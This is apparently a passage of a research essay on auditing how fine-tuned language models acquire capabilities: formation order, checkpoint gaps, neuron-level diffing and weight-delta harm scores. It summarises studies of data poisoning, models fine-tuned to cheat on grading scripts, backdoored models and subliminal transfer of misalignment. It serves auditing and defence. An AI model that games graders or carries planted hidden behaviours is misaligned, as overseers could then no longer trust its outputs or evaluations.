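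Even retraining may not trace a behaviour to a single set of examples. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the original model. But when only 20% of the data were cheating examples and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the clean examples taught the model to link the bad behaviour to the special prompt instead of to programming tasks in general. An auditor who fine-tuned a model on the cheating examples alone would wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

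Formation order is least useful for telling whether a capability was an intended target of training or a side effect. Two runs with the same starting weights and the same gradients produce the same checkpoints, whatever their designers intended. The training examples are better evidence, although they can also mislead. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's misalignment from data that look harmless. The misalignment transferred even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored its tokens.

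The side effects of narrow fine-tuning may leave a recognisable pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) proposes that they spread most to prompts that the model already represented similarly to the fine-tuning prompts. An auditor could measure that similarity at the last checkpoint before fine-tuning and compare it with where the behaviour later appeared. This method uses an intermediate checkpoint, but not the order in which components formed.

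### One new component or three

A hypothetical example shows what formation order can add to a claim that a model reused existing components. During fine-tuning, a model learns to look up values in tables. One component finds the row, another finds the column, and a third copies the value to the output. This circuit could have formed in two ways. In the *addition* history, the model could already find rows and copy values, and fine-tuning adds the column finder. In the *construction* history, fine-tuning builds all three components.

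The three-number model, in which the circuit works when the product of the three strengths is 1, gives a prediction for each history. In the addition history, the row finder and the copier start at 1 and the column finder starts at 0.1. In the construction history, all three start at 0.1. In a second version of the construction history, the row finder and the copier also earn partial credit, for example because both help with ordinary text. Each cell below gives the strength of the row finder and the copier, then that of the column finder.

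| History | Before fine-tuning | After 1 time unit | After 2 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.18, 0.63 | 1.21, 0.68 |
| Construction, no partial credit | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Construction, with partial credit | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.32 | 1.04, 0.72 |

Construction without partial credit is easy to recognise, because all three components rise together after a plateau of about eight time units. Construction with partial credit looks much more like addition. In both of these cases, the row finder and the copier are ahead of the column finder at every checkpoint saved during fine-tuning, and by the second checkpoint the component strengths are also similar between the two cases.

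The old components also strengthen in the addition history, from 1 to 1.21, because strengthening any factor of the product reduces the remaining error. Fine-tuning therefore didn't necessarily build every component that it changed.

How much an observation should move the auditor depends on how much more likely it is under one history than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{addition}\mid\text{observation})}{P(\text{construction}\mid\text{observation})} = \frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{addition})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{construction})}\times\frac{P(\text{addition})}{P(\text{construction})}.$$

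Suppose the two histories are equally likely beforehand, and the column finder forms last in every case of addition and in 90% of cases of construction. Seeing it form last raises the probability of addition only from 50% to 53%.

Speed is slightly more informative. The column finder reaches 0.5 after 0.6 time units under addition and after 1.4 under construction with partial credit. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models, which learn new facts more efficiently when those facts relate to facts they have already learned. But halving the learning rate would double the number of steps in either history, so an auditor would need a comparison run to know what counts as fast.

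An auditor can best distinguish the two histories at the last checkpoint before fine-tuning, by forcing attention onto the right column to stand in for the missing column finder. The auditor then checks whether the model can look up values without further training. Under addition, the product becomes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the circuit works at once, whereas under construction it becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the intervention has almost no effect. If the test succeeded in 95% of addition cases and 5% of construction cases, a success would raise the probability of addition from 50% to 95%.

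A success shows that the model *could* have reused its old components, but fine-tuning might have built a second row finder anyway. To check, the auditor can remove the original row finder from the fine-tuned model and see whether the model can still read tables. To find out whether the old component also helped the new one form, the auditor needs a forked-run experiment. Barez and colleagues use this term for two or more training runs that continue from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. One run would keep the old row finder and the other would start without it. If the new component formed much later in the second run, that would show that the old one had helped. A short delay would be ambiguous, since the model might have rebuilt the old row finder.

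### Which difficulties have a remedy

If two training histories produce the same formation order, an auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the test before fine-tuning. Real models can also reach nearly the same outcome by different routes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical, finance and sports data, and all three gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, at rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively. An auditor could hardly tell the medical model from the sports model by those rates alone.

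An auditor can deal with turnover by rescoring every component at every checkpoint. Otherwise, the removal test in the table-reading case could fail. If the job of finding rows moved from one head to another during fine-tuning, removing the original head would do no harm, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had never used it. Heads can also change jobs. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads turn into function vector heads, which carry information about what task a set of examples illustrates. An auditor who dated such a head by when it first specialised would date its new job too early.

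Testing heads in groups can reveal redundant ones, but it is practical only when there are few candidates. Eight heads form 255 possible groups, and a large model has far more heads, so an auditor would have to choose which groups to test and could miss a duplicate.

Coarse checkpoints are more of a problem, because nobody can recover a checkpoint that was never saved. Let $s$ be the last checkpoint without a component and $e$ the next one, which has it. A record shows that component A formed before component B only if

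$$e_A \le s_B.$$

Public checkpoints sometimes meet this condition. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* finds that OLMo 2 had a previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but couldn't yet continue repeated text. It could by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens. The order is clear, but the ability could have appeared at any point in the 20 billion tokens between those checkpoints. Each set-up also has only one public run, so an auditor can't tell whether another run would give the same order.

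Many checkpoint records are too sparse even for this. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) chose models partly for their relatively dense checkpoints, but still used only about 20 from each, spread over as much as a trillion tokens. Induction heads can form within about 2.5 billion tokens. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saved checkpoints often at first and less often later, because storing every step would take too much space. This schedule suits circuits that form early, but a capability that appears late would emerge where the checkpoints are furthest apart.

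If the developer kept the data order and the optimizer's state (such as Adam's running averages), it can rerun the missing stretch of training from the preceding checkpoint and save more often. The rerun may not match the original exactly, so it should at least reproduce the next saved checkpoint closely before anyone relies on it.

Attention scores, ablation and weight probes can date the same components differently. An auditor can partly address this by using several measures and claiming an order only where they agree, but in many cases they won't. The auditor also has to choose what counts as one component. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that it is still unclear what counts as a circuit, and that some predictions about how circuits compete depend heavily on the definition. In the table-reading case, someone who treated the row finder and column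 finder as one component would describe the addition history as an old component that improved.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The closest evidence comes from model diffing, which compares two models, often a base model and its fine-tuned version. Anthropic likens it to tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so they don't have to review the whole program. Such a comparison can show what existed before fine-tuning and what changed, but not the order in which the changes happened.

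Shone and Dunlap's comparison of individual neurons, published by Anthropic in November 2026, is the part of this work most directly relevant to reuse. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, using models deliberately trained to have a backdoor, emergent misalignment or a trait acquired through subliminal learning. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that auditors can use neurons to help find hidden behaviours.

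That makes something like the addition history plausible for these behaviours. It doesn't show how many components were old, or in what order the model connected them. The models' makers also added these behaviours deliberately, so they may not resemble a capability that arises unplanned in a much longer training run.

Comparing neurons avoids a problem that affects learned features. Many diffing methods train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activations into features. Barez and colleagues warn that these methods can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one whose direction has rotated, and claims about reuse depend on that distinction. A neuron keeps its place in the network, so it doesn't need to be matched up again after training. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap,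 2026), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, which makes single neurons more reasonable units of comparison than earlier work suggested. Turnover remains a problem, though, because a function can still move from one neuron to another.

Another approach uses only the total change in the weights, $\Delta W$, to estimate what fine-tuning aimed at. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a base model purely to comply with harmful requests, and others purely to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. The average change in the first group is $\mu_C$, and the average over the other two kinds is $\mu_N$. They then approximate the change in an unknown model as a mixture of the two, and score it by the harmful share:

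$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}.$$

For example, if the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.6$, the score is about 0.33. Across fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score's rank correlation with the proportion of harmful training examples was 0.986 to 0.992.

A test more useful to an auditor compared matched pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse them. The score separated the compliant models from the refusing ones well, so it reflects what the training taught and not merely which prompts the models saw. However, both behaviours were direct targets of training, so the test doesn't show whether the score could distinguish a targeted behaviour from a side effect.

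This method can't reveal formation order, even in principle. $\Delta W$ is the sum of all the training steps, so two runs that end at the same weights get the same score, regardless of which component formed first. The method also needs reference models trained from the same base for the behaviour being checked, so somebody has to suspect that behaviour beforehand.

Comparing outputs has a different weakness: it can mislead an auditor about the training data even when it correctly identifies what changed in the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose scores differ most between a base model and its fine-tuned version. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the method picked out words about baking. But for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences generated by another model, it picked out "cat", "kitten" and "kitty".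 An auditor who took those words as a description of the training data would look for documents about cats that didn't exist.

### Audits so far, and who has the checkpoints

No published audit appears to have used formation order to establish how a model acquired a capability. Audits of finished models do already use interpretability. For example, when Anthropic (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used a method that turns a model's activations into written explanations. Those explanations describe what the model is computing, not how it learned to do so. Kendiukhov argues that safety work should move from auditing models after training to monitoring them during it, which would make precursor forecasts more useful than a reconstruction afterwards. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective.

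Anyone can try the reconstruction on some open models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses public checkpoints of Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, including three training stages of OLMo 3. Records of fine-tuning are less detailed. For the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, the paper uses all seven released checkpoints, which are mostly 60 steps apart. If a component formed and a capability followed within the same 60 steps, both would first appear at the same checkpoint.

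An outside auditor of a closed model depends on the developer for checkpoints, the data order and the means to retrain, and it is unclear how often developers provide them. A complete record would be expensive to store and sensitive to share. But the most informative tests in the table-reading case need only the last checkpoint before fine-tuning, the finished model, and permission to alter activations in both.
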